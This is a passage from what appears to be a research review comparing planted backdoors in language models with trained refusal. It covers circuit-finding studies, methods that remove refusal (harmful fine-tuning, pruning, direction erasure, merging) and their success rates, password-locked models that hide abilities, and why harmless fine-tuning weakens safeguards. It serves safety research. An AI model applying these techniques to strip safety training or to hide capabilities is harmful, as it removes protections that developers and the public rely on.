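The researchers located the relevant attention heads by activation patching. They gave a model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output a with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation y became:

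$$\Delta = \log p\big(y \mid x_{\text{fake}},\; a \leftarrow \bar a_{\text{real}}\big) - \log p\big(y \mid x_{\text{fake}}\big)$$

They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English contexts with French or German ones, to find the heads that normally carry the output language. The ten most important heads on each list had between three and six in common, while two random lists would share almost none.

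Switching off the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts, so removing the backdoor this way would damage their German. French showed no comparable effect in the two larger models, perhaps because they trained on so much French that it became a default. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

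These results weaken one possible contrast between backdoors and refusal, because a planted behaviour, like refusal, can overlap with the model's ordinary abilities, at least when its payload is something the model already does.

### One search for both behaviours

The studies so far used different methods on different models, which makes the overlap hard to judge. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to both backdoors and trained refusal in the same model.

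Earlier methods scored components one at a time. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a 2025 method called Backdoor Attribution switches off each attention head h and measures how much less likely the payload becomes:

$$I(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{payload} \mid x) - P(\text{payload} \mid x,\; h = 0)\big]$$

It then uses the highest-scoring heads to calculate a "backdoor vector" that can strengthen or weaken the behaviour. A 2024 method for finding safety heads uses almost the same score, but for refusal instead of the payload. Scores like these can miss components that matter only in combination, such as the dormant features Prakash and colleagues found.

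SafeSeek searches for a whole circuit at once. It gives every unit u in the model G an on-off switch m and adjusts all the switches together. The basic objective is:

$$\min_m \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x; G)\,\|\,p(y \mid x; G \odot m)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

The first term grows as the reduced model's output differs more from the full model's, and the second penalises every switch left on. Yu and colleagues extended this to look for both a small circuit that can produce the behaviour on its own and a large remainder that works normally without it. The units missing from the remainder are the removed set.

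Their closest match to trained refusal was a backdoor that made the model give a stock refusal whenever a prompt began with three unusual words. Attack success for the backdoor is the rate of these stock refusals, so removing the backdoor lowers it. Removing trained refusal raises attack success, because there it is the rate of answers that a separate safety model judges unsafe. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success is measured on prompts from the dataset used in the search, and the last two columns give the change in points on MMLU and on GSM8K, a mathematics test.

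| Units searched | Refusal | Share removed | Attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Planted | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Neurons | Trained | 0.32% | 0.8% → 96.1% | −5.5 | −5.2 |
| Attention heads | Planted | 3.61% | 100% → 6.6% | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Attention heads | Trained | 8.89% | 0.8% → 60.2% | −10.4 | −5.0 |
| Heads and neurons | Planted | 1.37% and 0.59% | 100% → 0.8% | −1.3 | −7.4 |
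| Heads and neurons | Trained | 3.03% and 0.79% | 0.8% → 96.9% | −5.5 | −2.9 |

For both backdoors and trained refusal, removing a tiny set of neurons almost completely reverses the behaviour. The effects carried over to different prompts, where the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.4% and the model without its trained refusal gave unsafe answers 96.6% of the time. However, removing trained refusal lowered the MMLU score by more than three times as many points as removing the backdoor.

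Both searches start from the same chat model and look at the same types of unit, and both circuits are tested for capability in the same way. The behaviour is also similar, since both circuits produce refusals. The MMLU scores have a reported spread of about half a point, which is too little to explain the gap.

Other differences could explain part of it, though. Yu and colleagues measured the backdoor's 1.6-point drop relative to the backdoored model, which had already lost 0.9 points when they planted the backdoor. The drop from the original model is 2.5 points. The two searches also gave different weights to keeping the remainder complete and keeping the circuit small, so the difference between 0.42% and 0.32% means little.

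The researchers also used very little training to plant the backdoor. They fine-tuned a low-rank adapter on 1,000 examples, only about 100 of them poisoned, and the payload was always a fixed response to a fixed phrase. Llama's refusals come from Meta's much more extensive training and have to cover many kinds of harm. A backdoor trained more thoroughly, or with a more varied payload, might be larger and harder to remove.

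Another of the paper's backdoors gives some support to this idea. Its trigger was looser (a poetic style), and its payload was a wrong classification. In Llama, removing it lowered the MMLU score by 3.3 points, and the backdoor still worked on 15% of familiar prompts and 30% of others. But in Qwen3 8B, removing it lowered the score by only 0.9 points, less than removing a backdoor triggered by the letters "cf" did.

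The mathematics scores don't show a consistent difference either. With heads and neurons together, removing the backdoor lowered the score more than removing trained refusal did. The drops listed for trained refusal also imply a starting score of 70.5, but the paper elsewhere gives 72.5 for the same model. MMLU is the only benchmark where removing trained refusal lowered the score more at all three levels.

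Yu and colleagues go further and call the circuits "orthogonal" to general abilities, but their own figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. The circuit that could produce the planted refusal by itself contained about 1.7% of Llama's neurons, and about 1.7% of Llama's neurons were in both this circuit and the "clean" remainder, which no longer had the backdoor. Nearly the whole circuit was therefore still present in the remainder. The search may have found a set of neurons that can produce the planted refusal, but not the set that the full model uses.

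The small circuit for trained refusal has a similar problem. It contained 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons and gave no unsafe answers, but a model with almost everything switched off might be unable to write any coherent answer, harmful or not. The researchers noticed this in another test, where a version of their search cut the backdoor's success to 0% but also cut the mathematics score to 0. The removal results are better evidence because the remaining model still works.

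### Where the weights for refusal are

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to add refusal instead of removing it. In each of two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training.

Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying the safety-trained model's attention weights into the counterpart produced 8 refusals, while copying the feed-forward (MLP) weights produced 61. Copying the feed-forward weights also caused more over-refusal, with the counterpart refusing 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 after copying the attention weights.

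Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers. A block in the middle part of the network had the largest effect by itself and came first in every search for the best combination. But it produced only 13 refusals, compared with 4 to 11 for each of the other six blocks. When the researchers copied all the weights of five consecutive layers, the first, middle and last groups produced 8 refusals each. In the second pair of models, no single block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. So the evidence that refusal depends on feed-forward weights is much stronger than the evidence that it depends on layers at any particular depth.

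The blocks also interacted. The best six produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh lowered the number to 61. This is another reason to be careful with methods that score components separately.

The difference between attention and feed-forward weights matches a pattern in Yu and colleagues' results. Removing attention heads nearly disabled the planted backdoor but only partly disabled trained refusal, even though the refusal search removed more than twice as many heads. This may be because attention heads can recognise a fixed phrase fairly directly, whereas recognising harm takes more processing.

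Attention still plays a role in refusal. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. When they added a suffix designed to prevent refusal, these heads shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix, and the refusal signal weakened. The transplants may understate this role because they transfer only what differs between the two models. If the heads could already detect harm in a request before safety training, copying them would add little.

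### How separable is refusal?

The 5.5-point drop in Llama suggests that refusal is entangled with general knowledge, but Arditi and colleagues found almost no drop when they permanently removed the refusal direction. In the largest model from each of the five families they studied, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, but that test includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

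Switching off a neuron removes everything it contributes, including to unrelated tasks, whereas erasing a direction removes only one component of the activations. Trained refusal can therefore share neurons with ordinary abilities while its signal remains fairly easy to separate from them.

Entanglement therefore protects refusal less than the neuron results suggest. Disabling whole components should damage the model more when the target is trained refusal than when it is a lightly planted backdoor. Targeting only the signal may avoid most of that damage, although the redundant features and the Llama 2 results show that removing one signal does not always end refusal.

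## Which backdoor removal methods should work on refusal, and do they?

Attackers who want to remove refusal start with most of what backdoor defenders lack. They know the trigger, and they know the payload because a refusal is easy to spot. They often have a clean reference model, since many developers of open-weight models also publish the base model, which has had only pretraining. They also only need the model to use knowledge it already has, rather than learn a new skill.

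Finding the trigger is usually the hardest part of removing a backdoor, and defenders who can't find it have to use indirect methods. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, the defender plants a second backdoor and then removes it, hoping that the removal will spread to the unknown one, as it sometimes did for Bouger and colleagues. An attacker trying to remove refusal already knows the trigger, which is a harmful request. If refusal is otherwise like a backdoor, methods that need the trigger should work well on it, and methods that search for the trigger or work without it should be unnecessary.

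Each of these advantages has limits. Harmful requests cover many subjects, so training on a few might not affect the rest. The base model is an imperfect reference because it lacks all chat training, not just refusal training. Developers also train refusal much more thoroughly than researchers train most backdoors.

### A toy example

A small calculation illustrates why knowing the trigger matters so much. It is not a model of any real network. Suppose a single planted weight, b, produces the unwanted behaviour in proportion to the strength of the trigger, t. The output is bt, the target is 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1:

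$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(bt)^2, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b - 0.1\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (1 - 0.1\,t^2)\,b$$

In clean fine-tuning against an exact trigger, t is 0 and b never changes. In known-trigger training, t is 1, so b shrinks by 10% at each step and loses 90% of its value in about 22 steps. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones partly activate refusal, which corresponds to a t between 0 and 1. If t is 0.2, b shrinks by only 0.4% at each step, because the update depends on the square of t. Losing 90% then takes about 575 steps, roughly 26 times as many as when t is 1.

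The value 0.2 is arbitrary. In real networks, clean training also changes weights that the planted behaviour shares with other behaviours, so a backdoor can fade even if the trigger never appears.

Adding a second weight, c, shows how a behaviour can disappear without being deleted. Let the output be (b + c)t, with b starting at 1 and c at 0. Both weights receive the same update at every step, so training stops when b is ½ and c is −½. The behaviour is gone, but half of the planted weight remains, so anything that resets c to 0 brings back half of the behaviour.

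### Fine-tuning on harmless requests

By this reasoning, harmless fine-tuning should hardly affect a backdoor with an exact trigger but should slowly weaken refusal. Two experiments seem to fit. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, the trigger still produced the planted refusal 92% to 100% of the time. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on instructions from the same public collection. The share of its replies to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose to 53% with 10 instructions and to 94% with 100.

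The contrast is much smaller when both kinds of refusal are in the same model. Kim and colleagues tested newer models, from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and the fine-tuning that left the planted refusal intact raised the share of harmful responses by only 2 to 8 percentage points. They used a classifier to judge whether each response was harmful, while Wei and colleagues used a looser standard and counted any reply without a refusal phrase.

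An exact trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor survives either. The same clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of an insult backdoor from 100% to between 0% and 22.5%. Kim and colleagues planted the refusal backdoor with 1,500 extra examples of normal behaviour, which may have taught the models to respond to the trigger more precisely and could explain the difference.

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, gives a broader comparison. As predicted, harmless fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B Instruct led to a lower average harmfulness score (0.35 out of 1) than malicious attacks did (0.85). But for each attack, the researchers searched over many training configurations and kept the most harmful one that met their limit on capability loss. Someone fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose would not choose a configuration that way, so 0.35 probably overstates how harmful a model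 becomes by accident.

### Fine-tuning on harmful requests

Backdoor research most clearly predicts that known-trigger removal should work on refusal. In image classifiers, exact purification was effective and durable, and in language models the same approach almost eliminated an insult backdoor. Li and colleagues also tried it on a backdoor that chose among several insults, where it reduced attack success to 0%, while clean fine-tuning left it at 100%. Refusals also vary in wording, and this result suggests that the variation will not protect them from known-trigger removal.

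For refusal, the equivalent is training a model to answer harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) gave an early demonstration in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, using one GPU and spending less than $200. Meta had put considerable effort into the safety of Llama 2-Chat, including reinforcement learning and repeated adversarial testing. The original 70B model refused 95% of 783 harmful questions that the researchers had assembled, and the fine-tuned one refused 0.6%. Its scores barely changed on MMLU (0.62 to 0.63) and HellaSwag, a test of common sense (0.82 to 0.83).

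The 783 questions covered the same kinds of misuse as the training data, so they were a fairly easy test. On 520 harmful instructions written by other researchers, the model refused five. Lermen and colleagues also asked 103 questions about copyright, which the training had not covered. Adding these raised the overall refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies that the model refused about a dozen of the copyright questions. Removal had therefore spread well beyond the training topics, though not completely. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

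Hossain and colleagues show that little has changed since. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack while staying within the benchmark's limit on lost capability.

The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 with a low-rank adapter. The other three attacks, including one that plants a backdoor to switch refusal off, averaged 0.76 to 0.79. All six are versions of known-trigger training, and the small differences between them suggest that the details matter less than having the trigger.

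The few larger models tested were no more resistant than the smaller ones. With the low-rank attack, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B.

The benchmark also includes base models, which resemble the never-backdoored networks that Min and colleagues used as a comparison. If refusal training were durable, models with it should be much less harmful than base models after the same attacks. Qwen3 4B was somewhat less harmful, averaging 0.76 under malicious attacks against 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama family, the chat models were more harmful than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied.

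Known-trigger training failed on one backdoor, which Kim and colleagues planted to insert a secret key into computer code. After training with the real trigger, the backdoor still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time. This is probably because the trigger only affected programming requests, but the removal training attached it to general instructions, which the models already answered normally. In the toy example, t was close to 0 even though the trigger was in the prompt. Someone who trains on real harmful requests is less likely to make this mistake, because the request itself activates the refusal.

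The same study comes close to testing whether removal spreads from a planted refusal to a trained one. Known-trigger training cut the planted refusal to 0.5% of triggered prompts in all four models that had it. It also raised the rate of harmful responses to ordinary harmful requests by 12 to 19 percentage points, to between 19% and 23%. Removal may have spread to the trained refusal, or it may only have undone extra caution that came from planting a refusal. The second explanation fits the results for models with the code backdoor, which had no planted refusal and already gave harmful responses to 23% to 25% of the same requests.

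### Pruning

Fine-Pruning, an early defence for image classifiers, removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. It should be bad at removing refusal, because refusal shares many neurons with ordinary abilities. Pruning should work better for an attacker who can use harmful requests to find the parts of the model involved in refusal, but it should reduce capability more than pruning a backdoor does.

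Wei and colleagues estimated how much each individual weight in Llama 2 Chat (which they call a neuron) mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. When they removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the tests offer two choices and three offer four, so the model had also lost nearly all the ability that these tests measure.

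Removing weights worked better when the researchers spared those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing less than 3% then stopped nearly all refusals and kept accuracy above 0.5. The researchers call this damage mild, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

Removing low-rank components, which are patterns spread across many weights, disabled refusal with less damage to the model's other abilities. One such change left accuracy at 0.58, and the model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests in normal use and more than 90% under two adversarial conditions. This agrees with the earlier comparison, in which erasing a direction did much less damage than SafeSeek's removal of whole neurons.

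Wei and colleagues also tried to protect refusal by freezing the weights that mattered most for it. They froze 67% of the weights and fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless instructions. The model still replied to 89% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Fine-tuning can apparently work around the original refusal mechanism while leaving it in place, much as c cancelled b in the toy example.

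### Projection

Projection, which erases a direction, should suit refusal, but redundant directions could leave some refusals behind.

The results from Arditi and colleagues in the previous section fit this prediction, with Llama 2 as the main holdout. Kim and colleagues later measured how much the extra directions matter, using models with an insult backdoor and harmful requests that those models had refused:

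- In Gemma 3 4B, erasing one direction at a single layer cut refusals from 95% to 48%, and erasing four cut them to 18%.
- In Qwen3 4B, the same changes cut refusals from 96% to 70% and 44%.

Random disturbances as large as the four-direction erasure also reduced refusals, to between 56% and 81%, so part of the erasure's effect comes from general disruption. Refusal looks sturdier than the insult backdoor, which fell to 5.5% or less when the researchers removed its single direction. But they removed the backdoor's direction from many layers and the refusal directions from only one, which biases the comparison in refusal's favor.

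An attacker who wants to remove all refusals has a further advantage with this method, because they don't have to preserve some refusals while removing others. Kim and colleagues designed their backdoor defence to protect trained refusal, and it was least effective against planted refusals, which still worked on up to 15.5% of triggered prompts. The backdoor's direction overlapped heavily with the refusal directions that the defence was protecting, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 in Qwen.

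### Substitute triggers and clean models

Trigger reconstruction should be unnecessary for refusal, but the repair that follows it is hard to transfer. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, the defender identifies the trigger and then uses a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher. The teacher receives a prompt without the trigger, and the model being repaired learns to match its predictions when the trigger is present. The defender needs neither a clean model nor correct answers. But a harmful request has no harmless equivalent, so a frozen copy of a model that refuses would only teach more refusal.

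An attacker might instead search for an input that switches refusal off. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar attack, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it raised harmfulness much less than fine-tuning did.

Distillation was poor at removing backdoors from language models. Li and colleagues found that Neural Attention Distillation left attack success rates between 83% and 94%, presumably because the teacher passed the backdoor on. Removing refusal this way would require a teacher that answers harmful requests. An attacker with a teacher as capable as the target could use the teacher instead, so the method makes sense only with a weaker teacher, and none of these studies tests that case.

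Li and colleagues tested a merging method that mixes a backdoored model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result. It removed the backdoor completely and lowered MMLU scores by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Merging a chat model with its base model should weaken refusals, but it should also weaken the other effects of chat training.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such merges for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the share of base weights grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that merging creates no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. It does not consider that a merged model might follow instructions better than the base model while refusing less than the chat model. The drop in safety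 scores supports the prediction only indirectly, because toxic text is a rough proxy for refusal.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes a case where refusal survived merging. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to classify harmful prompts and another to refuse them, then merged the two in four ways. Every merged model kept the refusals and lost most of its ability to classify. Refusal training had changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much as classification training. So merging with a model that lacks a behaviour does not reliably remove it, because the larger weight change can dominate. Both copies also started from a chat model that may already have refused some requests, which would have helped refusal survive.

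### How the predictions compare with the results

In the table below, "still works" gives the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload after removal.

| Method | Result on backdoors | Prediction for refusal | Result on refusal | Capability cost when removing refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Still works on 0% to 100%, depending on the backdoor | Weakens it slowly | From a rise of 2 to 8 points in harmful responses to 94% of replies without a refusal phrase | At most 10% of the MMLU-Pro score, by TamperBench's rule | Right direction, but the size is unpredictable |
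| Known-trigger training | Usually works on 0.5% or less; failed on a code backdoor | Removes nearly all of it cheaply | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% in Llama 2 70B; all 21 models in TamperBench were vulnerable to at least one attack | None on MMLU in Llama 2 70B | Confirmed |
| Pruning | Fine-Pruning left 0% to 37% in image and speech models | Works if harmful requests guide it, at a higher cost than for backdoors | Nearly all refusals stopped after removal of under 3% of weights | Average accuracy fell from 0.58 to somewhere above 0.5 | Confirmed, mainly in Llama models |
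| Projection | Insult backdoor still works on 2.5% to 5.5% | Works, but may need several directions | Most refusals stopped in most models; Llama 2 with safety instructions resisted | −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU in the largest models tested | Mostly confirmed |
| Trigger reconstruction | Works if the substitute is close enough | Unnecessary, and the repair may not transfer | No direct test | Unknown | Untested |
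| Distillation | Still works on 83% to 94% in language models | Needs a teacher that complies | No direct test | Unknown | Untested |
| Merging with a clean model | Still works on 0%, after further fine-tuning | Weakens it along with other chat training | Toxicity safety fell to about base level; refusal survived a merge with another fine-tuned model | Hazardous knowledge nearly unchanged | Indirect and mixed |

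### Password-locked models

Most planted backdoors add something unwanted to a model's output, whereas refusal withholds an ability. The closest planted equivalent is a password-locked model, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Such a model performs a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. In the notation used earlier for backdoors, the training objective is roughly:

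$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,\, y_{\text{weak}};\, \theta)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x_{\text{password}},\, y_{\text{strong}};\, \theta)\big]$$

The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The locked abilities were programming, mathematics, criticizing faulty code and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. The researchers then tried to recover these abilities without the password by fine-tuning on good answers. This corresponds to known-trigger training, because every prompt without the password activates the lock.

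For the tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Because so few examples were needed, the lock must have suppressed the abilities without removing them. By analogy, refusal should also be quick to remove.

Unlocking also spread across subjects. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training on either programming or mathematics helped unlock the other. This usually happened even when each area had its own password, although the results for MMLU varied by subject. Lermen's results on copyright questions show a similar spread for refusal.

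The lock's durability seems to depend on how developers install it. In a toy task, very small models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning. Locks installed with more data were also harder to remove. But a small number of examples still unlocked every model.

The analogy is imperfect. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained their locked models to be good at the hidden tasks, which may have made the abilities unusually easy to recover. But a chat model uses much of the knowledge behind a refused answer whenever it responds to a related harmless request, so that knowledge should be at least as accessible. Refusal is also easier to detect because it is explicit, whereas a locked model's poor answer might be the best it can do.

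The quality of the examples may be a more important limit. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from a weaker model outperformed that model, but often remained well below their own performance with the password. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the remaining performance if someone could recognise correct answers and the locked model sometimes produced them.

An attacker who isn't an expert may be unable to write or recognise good answers to dangerous technical questions. Such an attacker could stop a model from refusing and still not get the model's best answers. TamperBench can't show whether this happens, because its harmfulness score measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both.

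## Why can harmless fine-tuning weaken refusal, and can refusal be restored?

Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors that survived extensive safety training, yet fine-tuning a model on a few ordinary instructions can weaken refusal. This is puzzling if refusal works like a backdoor, because the fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests and so should rarely activate refusal.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, could undo a GPT model's safeguards, according to *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). More surprisingly, they found that safeguards weakened after training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* also describes this result.

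### How much refusal is lost

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on Alpaca. They then sent the models harmful requests and used GPT-4o mini to classify each response as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Harmless examples | Weights trained | Unsafe responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | All | 75.4% | 55.0% |
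| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | Low-rank adapter | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | Low-rank adapter | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | None | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | All | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | Low-rank adapter | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 | Low-rank adapter | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The highest figure, 75.4%, comes from Llama after it had lost a fifth of its MMLU score, and few people would keep a model that had become that much worse. But Qwen lost only about 6% of its score, so general damage probably doesn't explain its 63.6%.

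People usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore trained adapters on four tasks with checkable answers and kept the versions that did best on each task. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 5.1% of unsafe prompts before tuning and to between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards. Harmfulness generally rose in the first passes through the data and then fell as training continued.

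Some apparent losses of safety were errors by Llama Guard, the automated judge. One of the training tasks was a multiple-choice science test, which teaches a model to reply with a single letter. A Qwen3 4B model trained on it also gave mostly single-letter replies to harmful requests, and Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The results also depended on the set of harmful prompts. After training on school mathematics, the Llama model looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another.

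Zhang and colleagues found losses between these extremes. After tuning on mathematics, database queries or dialogue summaries, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to between 7.6% and 30.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. Tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised the rate to 95.5%. The effect isn't limited to small open models. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 0% to 12.4% after training on database queries. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B after adapter training on the same mathematics problems that did little damage in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests.

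Harmless tuning can therefore weaken refusal in current models, but how much depends heavily on the training method. Harmful examples are far more reliable.

### A broad trigger

If ordinary prompts partly activate refusal, training a model to answer them should weaken refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It found that harmless data did the most damage when it taught a model to answer requests it had been inclined to refuse and that change generalised. Ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage.

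Contrary to this account, a model can lose most of its refusals after training on data that has little in common with harmful requests, though resemblance to harmful data seems to affect how much refusal is lost. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, then tuned Llama on the 100 that matched least. The tuned model gave unsafe responses to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With a second ranking method, the figure was 66.7%. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, the examples ranked safest by the second method led to more unsafe responses than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

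The timing doesn't fit well either. In the toy example from the previous section, a partly activated behaviour fades slowly, losing only about 4% of its strength in ten steps. But when Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, most of the increase in harmful responses came in the first ten steps. Tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. With database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

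### The first few words

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal is easy to break because it depends mainly on how a response begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in reply to 96.1% of harmful requests. To see how deep the safety training went, they took harmful requests x with harmful answers y already written, and compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each token k:

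$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here π is a model's probability distribution over the next token, and D_KL is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

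The arithmetic of text generation makes this possible. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero just by stopping the model from starting it, even if the model would always finish the answer once started. The answer then never appears in ordinary testing. Qi and colleagues showed how much openings matter by supplying the first words of a base model's answers. Llama 2 7B with no safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot".

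This suggests how harmless data could weaken refusal. Chat models have learned to begin helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the summaries or database queries in a training set begin without one. The model therefore assigns high probability to the wrong first few tokens, so the first updates at those positions are large and may disrupt the openings of refusals too.

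Qi and colleagues tried two ways to limit the damage. The first, a warm-up, raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The second, a constraint, penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions, most strongly on the first five tokens. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response from Llama 2 7B Chat. Before fine-tuning, that share was 1.5%.

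| Harmless data | Ordinary tuning | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Starting training gently prevented most of the loss of refusal and hardly changed how well the model learned its new task. It made no difference when the model was trained on 100 harmful examples, after which 89% of responses were harmful. Much of the damage from harmless data therefore seems to be a side effect of how training begins, while harmful data weakens refusal directly.

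The evidence that the first tokens are responsible is more mixed. The constraint protects those tokens, but alone it did not help the model trained on summaries. Qi and colleagues note that the constraint has no effect at the first training step, so the damage may occur before it starts to work. Large early updates could also harm refusal through other parts of the response.

A shallow behaviour can be durable. The stock apology that Kim and colleagues planted must also have depended on its opening words, yet it survived fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which never contained its trigger. Ordinary training can affect refusal because refusal has a broad trigger, and shallowness may explain why refusal then breaks quickly.

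### Similarity to the safety data

A safeguard may also fail when later training data resembles the data used to train it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested this by starting from base models, so the researchers could choose the safety data themselves. They compared the activations for 7,774 harmful prompts and their refusals with the activations for a later task, such as summarising dialogues. They then trained one model on the refusals most similar to the task, another on the least similar and a third on a random selection, each mixed with ordinary conversations.

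After harmless tuning, models with the most similar safety data were more harmful than those with the least similar in all eight comparisons, which covered two sizes of Llama 2, two tasks and two amounts of safety data. The gap ranged from 3 to 10.33 percentage points. But in three of the comparisons, models with randomly selected safety data were more harmful than those with the most similar data, which is hard to explain if similarity is the main cause.

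The amount of safety data mattered more. After Alpaca tuning, Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 56.3% of harmful requests if it had been trained on 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, but to 32.3% if it had been trained on all 7,774. A model trained with no safety data did so for 55.3% after the same tuning, so the protection from the smaller set had disappeared.

### A pull back towards pretraining

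In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that because safety training uses far less data than pretraining, further training weakens a model's fit to the safety data more than its fit to the pretraining data.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Let γ measure how well the model compresses a dataset D, and let l be the amount of new training data as a fraction of the safety data. When l is small:

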